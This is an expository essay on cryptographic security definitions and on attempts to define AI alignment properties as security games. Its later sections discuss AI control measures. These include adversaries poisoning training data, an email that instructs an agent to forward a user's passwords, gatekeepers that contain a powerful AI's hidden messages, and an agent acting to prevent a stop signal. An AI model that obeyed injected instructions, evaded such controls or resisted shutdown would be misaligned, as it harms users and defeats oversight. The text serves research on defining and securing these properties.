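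RSA Laboratories, which published the standard, had already announced revisions in late 1997, so the attack was not the only reason for the move to OAEP. Protection was also becoming more efficient. Ronald Cramer and Shoup had just devised the first practical scheme with a proof of chosen-ciphertext security from standard assumptions. It required about twice as much computation as the simpler ElGamal scheme on which they built it.

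The web protocol's designers kept the old padding but had servers continue with a random secret when the format was wrong. This was meant to keep attackers from seeing any difference between correct and incorrect padding, but researchers kept finding differences. In 2018, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young used a variant of the attack to sign a message with the private key of facebook.com. iTnews Asia, in *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack*, reported a later variant that uses response times.

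### Signatures on gibberish

For digital signatures, Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest chose a demanding definition early. In a 1988 paper, they required a scheme to prevent even the weakest kind of break under the strongest attack on their list. The adversary receives the public key and may ask for signatures on any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. It wins if it then produces a valid signature on even one message it did not ask about. A scheme is unforgeable if every efficient adversary wins with only negligible probability.

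A forgery counts even if the new message is gibberish. Basic RSA signatures fail this test because a forger can choose the signature first. Raising any number to the public exponent gives a message for which that number is a valid signature. The forger can't control what the message says, but the forgery still matters because the designer of a signature scheme doesn't know what people will sign with it. If an application signs random-looking data, such as encryption keys, the signed gibberish could be accepted as a key.

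### When secure parts make an insecure whole

All these definitions concern one scheme at a time, but real systems combine many. *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2006) gives an example based on an observation by Rackoff. Two people run a secure protocol to agree on a secret key. Someone adds an instruction to reply "yes" to any message that contains the correct key and "no" to any other message. On its own, the change is harmless, because nobody can guess a long random key.

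Now the two people use the key as a one-time pad to encrypt either "buy" or "sell". An eavesdropper combines the ciphertext with the word "buy", which leaves the key if the message was "buy". The eavesdropper then sends the result to one of them in the key-agreement protocol. A reply of "yes" means the message was "buy", and "no" means it was "sell". The one-time pad has perfect secrecy and the key agreement is secure by itself, yet together they reveal the message. Canetti notes that some prominent definitions of secure key agreement, including one that Bellare and Rogaway published in 1993, allow this flaw.

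One response is to expand the definition to cover each new danger. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, argued that this makes definitions more and more complex while still covering only the settings people thought of. He wanted a definition that applies to a single protocol in isolation but guarantees its security in any setting.

Canetti started from an older idea, the ideal process. In the ideal process for an auction, an incorruptible auctioneer receives all the bids in private, works out the winner and announces only the result. A protocol for auctions is secure if an adversary can do no more damage to it than to an auction run by this auctioneer. His test uses an algorithm called the environment, which stands for everything outside the protocol, such as users, other protocols and other attackers. The environment chooses the inputs, receives the outputs and then outputs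 one bit, its guess about whether it interacted with the real protocol or the ideal process.

A protocol π is universally composable for a task F if for every efficient adversary A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every efficient environment E,

EXEC(π, A, E) ≈ EXEC(F, S, E).

The left side is the environment's output when it interacts with the real protocol and its adversary. The right side is its output when it interacts with the ideal process and the simulator, which must imitate the adversary convincingly. The ≈ means that the difference between the two outputs is negligible.

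In an earlier version of the test, the environment acted only before and after the protocol ran. Canetti let the environment exchange information with the adversary throughout the run, so the definition covers attacks that carry information from one running protocol into another. He proved that anyone who designs a larger system around the ideal process can replace that process with a protocol that meets the definition, without creating new weaknesses. Engineers can therefore analyse the parts of a system separately and combine the results.

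Some tasks, such as commitment, become impossible under universal composability. A commitment is the digital version of a sealed bid, which the receiver cannot read early and the sender cannot change later. Two people who don't trust each other cannot achieve a universally composable commitment just by exchanging messages, even over an authenticated line. The same is true of coin tossing and many other two-party tasks. Nearly all of these become possible again if everyone trusts some initial set-up, such as a public random string that nobody has manipulated, but then the guarantee also depends on that set-up. The framework is also hard to get right. Canetti revised it in 2005, 2013 and 2018, and wrote in the 2018 version that many important details had changed.

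### A natural definition that nobody can meet

Software companies would like to publish programs that people can run but not understand. The natural definition of such obfuscation requires the scrambled code to act as a black box, meaning that anything someone can efficiently compute from the code, they could also compute by running the program on inputs of their choice.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. A simplified version of their argument uses a program containing a secret and two long random passwords, a and b. If the input is a, the program returns b. If the input is the code of another program, it runs that code on a and outputs the secret if the result is b. Someone who can only use the program as a black box would have to guess a password to learn the secret. But someone who has the scrambled code can give it to the program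 as input. Because the scrambled code still returns b when given a, the program outputs the secret.

Barak and his colleagues also suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. An adversary picks two programs of the same size that always give the same outputs, and receives a scrambled version of one of them. The scrambling method is secure if no efficient adversary can tell which program it was. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to this goal, but for years it attracted little interest because it doesn't directly guarantee that anything stays hidden.

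Indistinguishability obfuscation turned out to hide a great deal. Suppose a program needs a secret key to work, and either of two keys would give exactly the same outputs. A version that contains only the second key cannot leak the first. Since nobody can tell the scrambled versions apart, the version that contains the first key cannot leak it either, because a leak would reveal which version it was. Naor and Yung had used two keys in a similar way in 1990. Cryptographers used more elaborate arguments of this kind to recover many, but not all, of the uses they had wanted from black-box obfuscation.

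Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first plausible method in 2013, but its security depended on a new and complicated assumption. It was also so inefficient that an early implementation turned a circuit of 16 logic gates into 31 gigabytes. Schneier (2020) reports in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that by 2020 cryptographers could achieve the weaker goal from realistic assumptions.

### How to judge a definition

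Shoup thought no test could definitively show that a definition is right, but he offered four criteria: it should match people's intuition, rule out all known attacks, be equivalent to other natural formulations, and help people prove larger protocols secure. He thought the last was perhaps the most important. Work on obfuscation shows that a definition must also be achievable, and that this can matter more than matching intuition. The black-box definition of obfuscation captures what people want but is unattainable in general, while the definition that replaced it seems almost irrelevant until one sees what people can prove with it.

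Agreement between definitions is good evidence that they are right, especially when researchers started from different concerns. Those who worried about altered bids and those who worried about stolen decryptions reached equivalent requirements under the strongest attack. Canetti's framework later led to essentially the same requirement for encryption, and its version of secure signatures matches the 1988 definition. But definitions can agree and still be too weak if researchers overlook the same thing an adversary can do. The three equivalent definitions of secure encryption known by 1986 all protected only against an eavesdropper.

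This supports the common objection that definitions lag behind attacks. Canetti lists encryption, commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and key agreement among the tasks whose first definitions proved insufficient in more complex settings. Attackers also exploit side channels, such as timing, which the early definitions left out. A proof may therefore give people confidence in a system that is secure only against older attacks.

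With chosen-ciphertext attacks, however, products lagged behind the definition. Cryptographers had the full definition by 1991, seven years before Bleichenbacher's paper, and a standard that met it would have resisted his attack. Shoup describes the alternative to proving security as adding random padding and hash functions until one feels good, waiting for someone to break the result, and adding more. Each patch stops the attacks its author knows about, while a proof, if its assumption is true, rules out every attack the definition covers, including ones nobody has imagined. An attacker who still gets through must have used an ability the definition left out. Cryptographers can then add that ability to the definition, which helps later schemes but not the people who were relying on the broken one.

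## Can alignment properties be defined the same way?

In the games that define secure encryption and signatures, anyone can check whether the adversary has won. The everyday words "private", "fair" and "harmless" have no such test. Researchers have tried to define all three the way cryptographers define security, with very different results.

### What one person's record changes

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a published database should reveal nothing about a person that an outsider could not learn without it. This requirement is close to semantic security, and in 2006 Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet it. For example, an insurer can learn something about every smoker from a study that links smoking to cancer, even smokers who weren't in the study. A ciphertext can be useless to everyone except the key holder, but published statistics have no key,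 so a reader they are meant to inform may also be trying to learn private facts about someone.

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith chose a different goal in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). They compared two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private, in today's terms, if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

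Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is small, changing one person's record hardly changes the odds of any result. The insurer still learns that smoking causes cancer, but it would have learned almost the same thing without any particular smoker's data.

A variant of randomised response, a survey method that Stanley Warner published in 1965, meets this definition. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader says "yes" with probability ¾ and anyone else with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If an official thought there was a 10 percent chance that a woman had evaded tax, hearing her "yes" would raise that estimate to only 25 percent.

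The survey still produces a useful figure. If a fraction p of people evaded tax, the expected share of "yes" answers is ¼ + p/2. So 350 "yes" answers suggest that p is about 20 percent, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The losses also add up predictably. If the woman answers the same question twice with fresh coins, the ratio can reach 9 and ε doubles. But the definition doesn't settle how large ε should be, or how much privacy people deserve. For the 2020 figures used to draw electoral districts, the US Census Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61 under a slightly relaxed version of the definition, which allows a ratio of more than 300 million. The definition did let critics see exactly what the Bureau had chosen.

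### Fairness has too many definitions

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Each side used a reasonable definition of fairness. A small invented example shows why a program may be unable to satisfy both.

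| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the program flags | 40 | 16 |
| Others the program flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The program could raise group B's false-alarm rate to match group A's 20 percent by wrongly flagging 16 people in group B instead of 4, but then only half of group B's flags would be correct.

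Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2016 that this follows from arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flags that are correct and t the share of reoffenders caught, then the false-alarm rate is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same in two groups and p is not, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores the same year. They required that a score mean the same thing in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect.

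Which condition to give up depends on whether a court is more worried about jailing harmless people or about scores that mean different things for different groups, and more mathematics will not settle that. Cryptographers faced a similar disappointment over obfuscation, but they found a weaker definition that achieves much of what they wanted. Researchers have not found a comparable definition of fairness.

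### A security game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues use the term AIOracle for any classifier, chatbot or agent with a learning phase and an inference phase. Learning may take several rounds, each with its own training data. At inference, the system receives a prompt and some context, such as the developer's instructions or a retrieved document, and returns a result. A predicate φ outputs true if the result is acceptable for that prompt and context, and false otherwise.

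They then define two properties. Completeness concerns ordinary use. A system is p-complete if, for every efficient way of choosing prompts and contexts without seeing the model, the result satisfies φ with probability at least p. Security concerns attack, and they define it with a game:

1. The challenger trains the model. If the rules allow it, the adversary sees the model or replaces the training data in some rounds.
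2. The adversary chooses a prompt and, if allowed, the context. It may also be allowed to query the finished model first.
3. The model produces a result.
4. The adversary wins if the result violates φ, unless the attack was trivial.

An attack is trivial if, for example, the adversary trains the model to answer that elephants can fly and then asks whether they can. A second predicate has to identify such cases. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate that completeness already permits. If a system is 99 percent complete and an adversary gets an unacceptable result 30 percent of the time, the adversary's advantage is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29.

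The two numbers make sense only together. A system that always fails has p = 0, yet it counts as perfectly secure because no adversary can make it perform worse than it does in ordinary use. Completeness is stricter than a benchmark score. It covers every efficient way of choosing questions, so a single question that the model always gets wrong brings p down to zero.

Villa and colleagues also prove a bound for systems that combine two models. One model, which they call creative, proposes an answer, and the other, which they call boring, accepts or rejects it. If the two are p₁-complete and p₂-complete for their own tasks, the combination is at least (p₁ + p₂ − 1)-complete. Two models that are each 99 percent complete therefore make a system that is at least 98 percent complete, but the bound falls to zero if each is only 50 percent complete. A similar sum bounds the adversary's advantage.

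The proof also needs the condition that an empty answer is acceptable whenever the boring model is right to reject. Otherwise, the formula would give a completeness of 100 percent to a system that never answers, such as a perfect filter paired with a creative model that is always useful and always harmful. Whether a refusal counts as helpful is one of the things developers and users disagree about most.

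### Cats, dogs and private training data

Villa and colleagues also prove that a strong form of confidentiality for training data conflicts with usefulness. In their privacy game, the adversary supplies all but one of the n training examples, plus two candidates for the last one. The challenger trains the model with one of the candidates, and the adversary has to guess which one was used. Suppose no adversary can guess correctly with probability greater than ½ + ε, where ε now stands for the advantage over random guessing.

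Take a model that learns to label pictures of cats and dogs. Start with n correctly labelled pictures and reverse one label at a time. Each reversal can change the chance that the model labels a new picture correctly by at most 2ε, because otherwise an adversary could use the change to detect the reversal. After n reversals, every label is wrong. A learning algorithm that treats the two words alike must now call cats "dogs" as reliably as it called them "cats" before. Its accuracy p has therefore fallen to 1 − p in n small steps, which gives

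p ≤ ½ + nε.

With 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, the model can be right at most 60 percent of the time. With the negligible ε that cryptographers want from encryption, it does barely better than chance.

However, once ε reaches 1/(2n), here 0.0005, the bound is 100 percent and rules nothing out. In the tax survey, someone who sees a person's answer can guess the truth with probability ¾, an advantage of ¼, and the survey is still worth running. So the proof rules out giving every training example secrecy as strong as encryption, but it does not rule out the weaker privacy that Dwork and her co-authors defined.

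Villa and colleagues suggest that developers treat confidential data separately, remove it before training or add a rule to φ against revealing it. Each option first requires another predicate to identify what is confidential.

### The missing predicate

The framework depends on φ, which Villa and colleagues state is "not implementable". In their example, a user asks when their next meeting is and the system replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. They conclude that nobody can define correctness or usefulness for general-purpose systems as an algorithm.

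Cryptographers can use a winning condition that nobody can check efficiently. In the game for zero-knowledge proofs, for example, an adversary wins by convincing the recipient of a false claim, and the challenger may have no quick way to tell that it is false. But the claim is either true or false, so "winning" has an exact meaning and people can prove theorems about it. By contrast, people disagree about what "helpful and harmless" means.

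The framework leaves that disagreement for whoever chooses φ to settle. Villa and colleagues accept that a model that teaches that elephants can fly meets its objectives if that is what the developer wants. A proof of security would show that outsiders cannot make the model depart from the developer's wishes, whatever those are.

The theorem about combining parts holds for any φ, so it can still help engineers compare designs. In Conseca, a proposed defence, one language model writes the security policy for another. Villa and colleagues object that this design assumes the first model is already secure, although attackers can manipulate it in the same way as the second. They could raise this objection without knowing what φ contains, but nobody could use the framework to certify that a particular chatbot is harmless.

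### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to supply the missing part. It proposes equipping an AI system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a reliable bound on the probability that it fails to.

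For a self-driving car, the specification might be a rulebook that ranks some rules above others. Not hitting pedestrians, for example, would rank above staying in lane. The world model would cover the car's own components, other road users, the road and the weather. While the car drives, monitors check whether conditions still match the model. If they don't, a simpler backup controller with fewer rules takes over.

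The world model is included because people usually care about outcomes. A verifier that checks only inputs and outputs can show that a car brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian, but not that the pedestrian survives. However, the guarantee is only as good as the model. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over 1,000 steps has at least a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, chance of being safe.

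Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (one that encodes everything humans might want in every context). Engineers already write specifications in the middle of the scale, such as a requirement that a drone stay inside a safe region. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the model believes to be harmful, but they have no reliable way to read a model's beliefs. They could also measure a proxy for harm, but Goodhart's law would make it unreliable. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar trouble with rules against lying or disobeying instructions.

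### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argued against such plans in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly agree. They would leave the model unverified and have it submit a proof with each solution. A small, trusted program called the gatekeeper would check the proof before the solution could affect anything.

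Hatfield-Dodds also objected that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model that only puts the temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part that melts at 80 degrees won't melt. She added that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

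Hatfield-Dodds replied that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and monitoring helps check whether it is. His objection does count against the word "guaranteed", which suggests something unconditional.

Ammann's kind of caution works less well for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing a single prediction of what a person will do with a set of possible behaviours, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. But some people will do something dangerous after reading almost any message. Almost no message would pass if the set included that behaviour, and anyone who leaves it out has to justify the omission.

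Hatfield-Dodds criticised *Provably safe systems* for wanting DNA-making machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thought would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, answered that he had in mind a machine that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. Ammann suggested testing whether any protein a virus carries could help it enter a human cell. That test would block some useful gene therapies and miss a sequence that codes for a poison. Both proposals replace "safe for humans" with a narrower property that a machine might be able to check.

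Even a narrow property can be awkward to define. Hatfield-Dodds has bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody will produce a mechanical lock that is formally verified to be unpickable and survives expert attack. The two sides had to name an arbiter, partly because they could not say in advance everything that would count as picking a lock.

Ammann concedes that the approach is poorly suited to making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. She sees it as a way to contain a powerful AI and still get useful work out of it. Suppose the AI must prove that its answer to a problem is the only correct one. Its only choice is then whether to give that answer or decline, so it can send a hidden message of at most one bit. But few tasks outside mathematics and engineering have exactly one right answer, so this protection is mostly useful where specifications are already easiest to write.

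### What the programme has produced

Dalrymple directed a programme based on these ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

The plan has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for the £59 million programme, the agency then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity, partly because companies were already making risky, powerful models openly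 available. In May 2026 Ammann, the new director, wrote in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely".

The programme is due to end in 2027. It has funded theory, software tools and early applications, including mathematical models of drug supply chains, but it has not demonstrated a general-purpose AI system with a guarantee of safe behaviour.

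Proofs about software have become much easier to produce. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI could write code together with a proof that it met its specification in 82 percent of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. On the simpler task of proving existing code correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. Faster theorem-proving does not define "harmless", however. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

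### Writing an alignment property as a game

A complete list of human values is probably impossible to specify, but alignment researchers might still write cryptographic-style definitions of narrower properties, such as honesty, staying within authorised tasks and accepting correction. Researchers similarly defined differential privacy without a complete theory of privacy.

The definition of differential privacy would not work for AI agents if copied directly. It avoids having to list which facts are sensitive by limiting the change in the probability of every possible output. A similar rule for an AI agent would require every event in the world to be almost as likely with the agent as without it. Such an agent would be harmless but unable to do its job, since "the report is finished by Friday" is also an event. Ammann's plan mentions a more workable version, which limits how much the agent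 raises the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, but this requires someone to specify which outcomes are harmful.

Staying within authorised tasks looks more promising. Suppose an agent handles a user's email. The game could go like this:

1. The challenger gives the adversary a copy of the agent.
2. The adversary chooses a task, a list of permitted actions and the contents of the inbox, including emails it has written itself.
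3. The agent works on the task while the challenger records every action.
4. The adversary wins if the record contains an action that is not on the list.

The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning, because an agent can always avoid forbidden actions by doing nothing. The definition is precise and does not use φ, and anyone can check who won. Engineers can meet it by placing a small program between the agent and the mail server to block every action not on the list. For the task "summarise my unread emails", the list might allow the agent only to read messages and show text to the user. The program would then stop the agent from forwarding the user's passwords, even if an email told it to.

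But this guarantee comes from the small program, and it would hold even for an agent that was trying to steal the passwords. It also doesn't ensure that the summary is accurate. If the user instead asks the agent to "deal with my emails", the list has to include sending and deleting. An agent that deleted every message and emailed the user's tax return to a stranger would still be taking only actions on the list. More detailed rules help a little. The user could allow replies only to people who have written first, but a stranger could get around that by writing first.

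The user wants the agent to take only actions that the user has authorised in a fuller sense, but the game has no satisfactory way to check this. In step 4, the challenger must decide whether the user authorised this particular reply, which the user has probably never thought about. If the challenger asks the user, the adversary can look for actions that the user will approve without understanding them. If the test is what the user would approve with full information, the game depends on a hypothetical person whose answers nobody has defined. A trained model could act as judge, but the adversary can try to fool it, and proving that the judge is right would again require φ.

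Defining honesty runs into a similar problem. A game can check whether a model answers arithmetic questions correctly, but lying means asserting what one believes to be false, so a general definition of honesty needs an account of what a model believes.

A definition of accepting correction could let the adversary choose when to send a stop signal, and the adversary would win if the agent took any action afterwards. Again, engineers can meet this definition from outside the agent, by cutting off its access. The harder problem is an agent that acts beforehand to prevent the signal from being sent. The definition could forbid the agent from influencing the operator's decision, but good work also makes the operator less likely to stop the agent. The definition would have to allow that influence while forbidding deception and threats, and "legitimate influence" is no easier to specify than "harmless".

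## What do security proofs assume, and how far can the assumptions be trusted?

Public-key encryption depends on assumptions that nobody has proved. Proving them would require proving that P ≠ NP, because public-key encryption can be secure only if some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. How far people can trust a security proof therefore depends on how closely it ties the scheme's security to the problem assumed to be hard, and on how well researchers have studied that problem.

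### A reduction, step by step

Taher ElGamal's encryption scheme, on which Cramer and Shoup later built theirs, adapts Diffie and Hellman's key agreement. Everyone knows a prime p and a number g, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. The recipient picks a secret x and publishes h = gˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random y and sends two numbers, gʸ and hʸ × m. The recipient raises gʸ to the power x, which gives hʸ, and divides the second number by hʸ to recover m.

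With p = 23, g = 2 and x = 6, the public key is 18. To encrypt 9 with y = 3, the sender computes 2³ mod 23 = 8 and 18³ mod 23 = 13. Since 13 × 9 mod 23 = 2, the ciphertext is (8, 2).

The proof assumes that the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard. A solver receives gˣ, gʸ and a third number Z, which is either gˣʸ or a random power of g, and has to say which. Suppose an adversary could win the guessing game against ElGamal 60 percent of the time. The solver could use it as follows:

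1. Give the adversary gˣ as the public key.
2. Let the adversary choose two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. Toss a coin to choose b, and hand over the pair gʸ and Z × m_b.
4. If the adversary guesses b correctly, answer "Z is gˣʸ". Otherwise, answer "Z is random".

If Z is gˣʸ, the pair is a real ciphertext and the adversary guesses correctly 60 percent of the time. If Z is random, Z × m_b is random too, and any adversary is right only half the time. The solver therefore answers "gˣʸ" noticeably more often when Z is gˣʸ than when Z is random, which contradicts the assumption.

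The assumption depends on details such as the choice of g. In the example, the powers of 2 cover only 11 of the 22 possible remainders, and messages must come from those 11. If g produced all 22, anyone could read the last bit of each exponent through the leak in Diffie and Hellman's function described earlier, then check whether the exponent of Z had the right last bit. The proof also covers only attackers who eavesdrop, not those who alter ciphertexts. Anyone who doubles the second number of a ciphertext doubles the message that the recipient decrypts.

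### What a loose reduction costs

The solver above runs barely longer than the adversary and keeps most of its success, so cryptographers call the reduction tight. Many reductions lose more. Suppose a system has 2⁴⁰ users, about a trillion, and an adversary wins by breaking any one user's encryption. The solver doesn't know which user the adversary will attack, so it picks one at random and hides its problem in that user's key. It picks correctly once in 2⁴⁰ times. If nobody can solve the problem with an advantage above 2⁻¹²⁸, the proof guarantees only that the adversary's advantage is at most

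2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸.

If the solver must also guess which of 2³⁰ messages the adversary will attack, the bound weakens to 2⁻⁵⁸.

Sometimes the loss is only a weakness of the proof. Bellare, Alexandra Boldyreva and Micali showed in 2000 that ElGamal encryption avoids the loss, because a solver can turn one Diffie-Hellman problem into a fresh one for every user. In other cases it is real. If 2⁴⁰ people encrypt the same known message, each with a random 128-bit secret key, an attacker who tries a single key has a 2⁻⁸⁸ chance of guessing someone's key. Longer keys make up for the loss, but designers often choose key sizes as if the reduction were tight, a habit the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised.

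### Why cryptographers share a few problems

Most public-key systems depend on the difficulty of one of three problems. RSA relies on factoring, and Diffie-Hellman relies on discrete logarithms, which means recovering x from gˣ. Many newer systems use learning with errors, in which an attacker must find secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong, such as 3a + 5b ≈ 12 modulo 17. Without the errors, the attacker could solve the equations with school algebra. ML-KEM, an American standard for agreeing on keys, relies on a version of this problem (Zhang, 2026, *What AI Cannot Solve*).

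An assumption gets more scrutiny when many schemes share it. If a hundred schemes all rely on factoring being hard, every attempt to factor tests them all, whereas few experts would examine any one of a hundred separate assumptions. Results on a shared problem can also be compared. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a 129-digit number as a challenge in 1977, volunteers factored it in 1994, and by 2020 the public record was 250 digits. Engineers used such records to choose key sizes.

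The drawback is that schemes relying on the same assumption all fail if it is false. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast method for both factoring and discrete logarithms that needs a large quantum computer. Nobody had built one, but his result led to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist attacks by such machines.

### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists could prove. He imagined a teacher trying to embarrass his brilliant pupil Gauss with problems whose answers are easy to check.

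| World | What the teacher can do | What cryptographers can build |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing, because Gauss solves every such problem | Little beyond the one-time pad |
| Heuristica | Find a hard problem, but only with as much effort as Gauss needs to solve it | Little more |
| Pessiland | Easily find problems that defeat Gauss, but without knowing the answers | Little more |
| Minicrypt | Set a problem that defeats Gauss and then show him the answer | Secret-key encryption and digital signatures |
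| Cryptomania | Agree on such a problem and its answer with another pupil while Gauss listens | Public-key encryption as well |

Nobody has proved which of these worlds we live in. A proof that P differs from NP would not settle the question, because it would rule out only Algorithmica. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption. If it broke them all, we would have only Minicrypt's tools, at least until somebody found new assumptions.

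### Assumptions that can be proved wrong

In 2003 Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could show they are false. An assumption is falsifiable if there is a public challenge that someone can solve only by refuting the assumption, and an efficient way to check the solution. The assumption that factoring large numbers is hard qualifies, because anyone can check claimed factors by multiplying them.

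For some assumptions about what an adversary "knows", a claimed refutation cannot be checked quickly. One such assumption is that anyone who receives g and gᵃ and produces a pair of numbers C and Cᵃ must have made C by raising g to a power they know. To refute it, someone would have to present a program that makes such pairs even though nobody could extract the power from it, and there is no quick way to test that the power cannot be extracted.

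An assumption can be falsifiable and still be useless. If a designer assumed that the new scheme is secure, anyone could refute the assumption by winning the security game, but a proof based on it would add nothing. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai made this point in a 2015 position paper criticising the growing number of assumptions tailored to particular schemes. They wanted assumptions that people could state and study without reference to the scheme.

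Tailor-made assumptions can show what may be possible, as the one behind the first plausible method of obfuscation did, and this is a reason to tolerate them. But until cryptographers can prove a scheme secure from a more familiar assumption, its users have little more evidence that it is secure than they would have for an unproved design.

### Lattices and the hardest case

The knapsack system failed partly because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy for the keys people use. Some lattice problems avoid this weakness. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find a point close to the origin. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could solve random instances of one lattice problem could also approximately solve certain problems on every lattice, including the hardest. Oded Regev proved a similar result for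 learning with errors in 2005, using a quantum reduction. A system based on these problems has no large class of accidentally weak keys, unless the corresponding worst-case problems are easy on every lattice.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because these reductions are too loose to give a useful estimate of security for keys of practical size. Most standards also speed up encryption by using structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers describes a large grid. The corresponding proofs only show that breaking the encryption is at least as hard as solving the problem on the hardest structured lattice, so they guarantee nothing if the structure itself makes the problem easy.

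### Public contests

A reduction cannot prove that the problem it starts from is hard. Cryptographers rely instead on people trying to solve the problem and failing, and they organise these attempts through public contests. For example, in 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals to replace the ageing cipher DES. It published fifteen candidates, researchers from many countries attacked them, and in 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design as AES.

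The contest for post-quantum systems took longer. NIST admitted 69 candidates in 2017. Its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists six conferences on them between 2018 and 2025. NIST (2024) announced the first three finished standards in August 2024.

Some candidates in NIST's contest were broken late in the process. In February 2022, Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST moved a scheme called SIKE into a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE used maps between elliptic curves, and two users had to publish some extra points so that both could compute the same key. Castryck and Decru exploited those points using a theorem from 1997. By then, the basic design had been public for eleven years. The contest kept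 SIKE from becoming a standard, but if the attack had been discovered slightly later, people might already have been relying on the scheme.

False alarms also test how well experts can judge their assumptions. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors. Within eight days, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error that Chen could not repair, and he withdrew the claim. Until then, leading experts could not say whether one of their main assumptions, that learning with errors is hard even for quantum computers, was false.

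By July 2026, AI systems were also finding attacks on cryptographic schemes. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude recovered working signing keys for a small version of HAWK, a lattice-based signature candidate, within hours. It also reports that Claude improved an attack that had been the best known since 2013 against a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten.

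### Two assumptions that fell in October 2026

Complexity theorists also organise their work around shared assumptions. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. Theorists long assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and used reductions to argue that the exponents for many other problems could not be lowered either.

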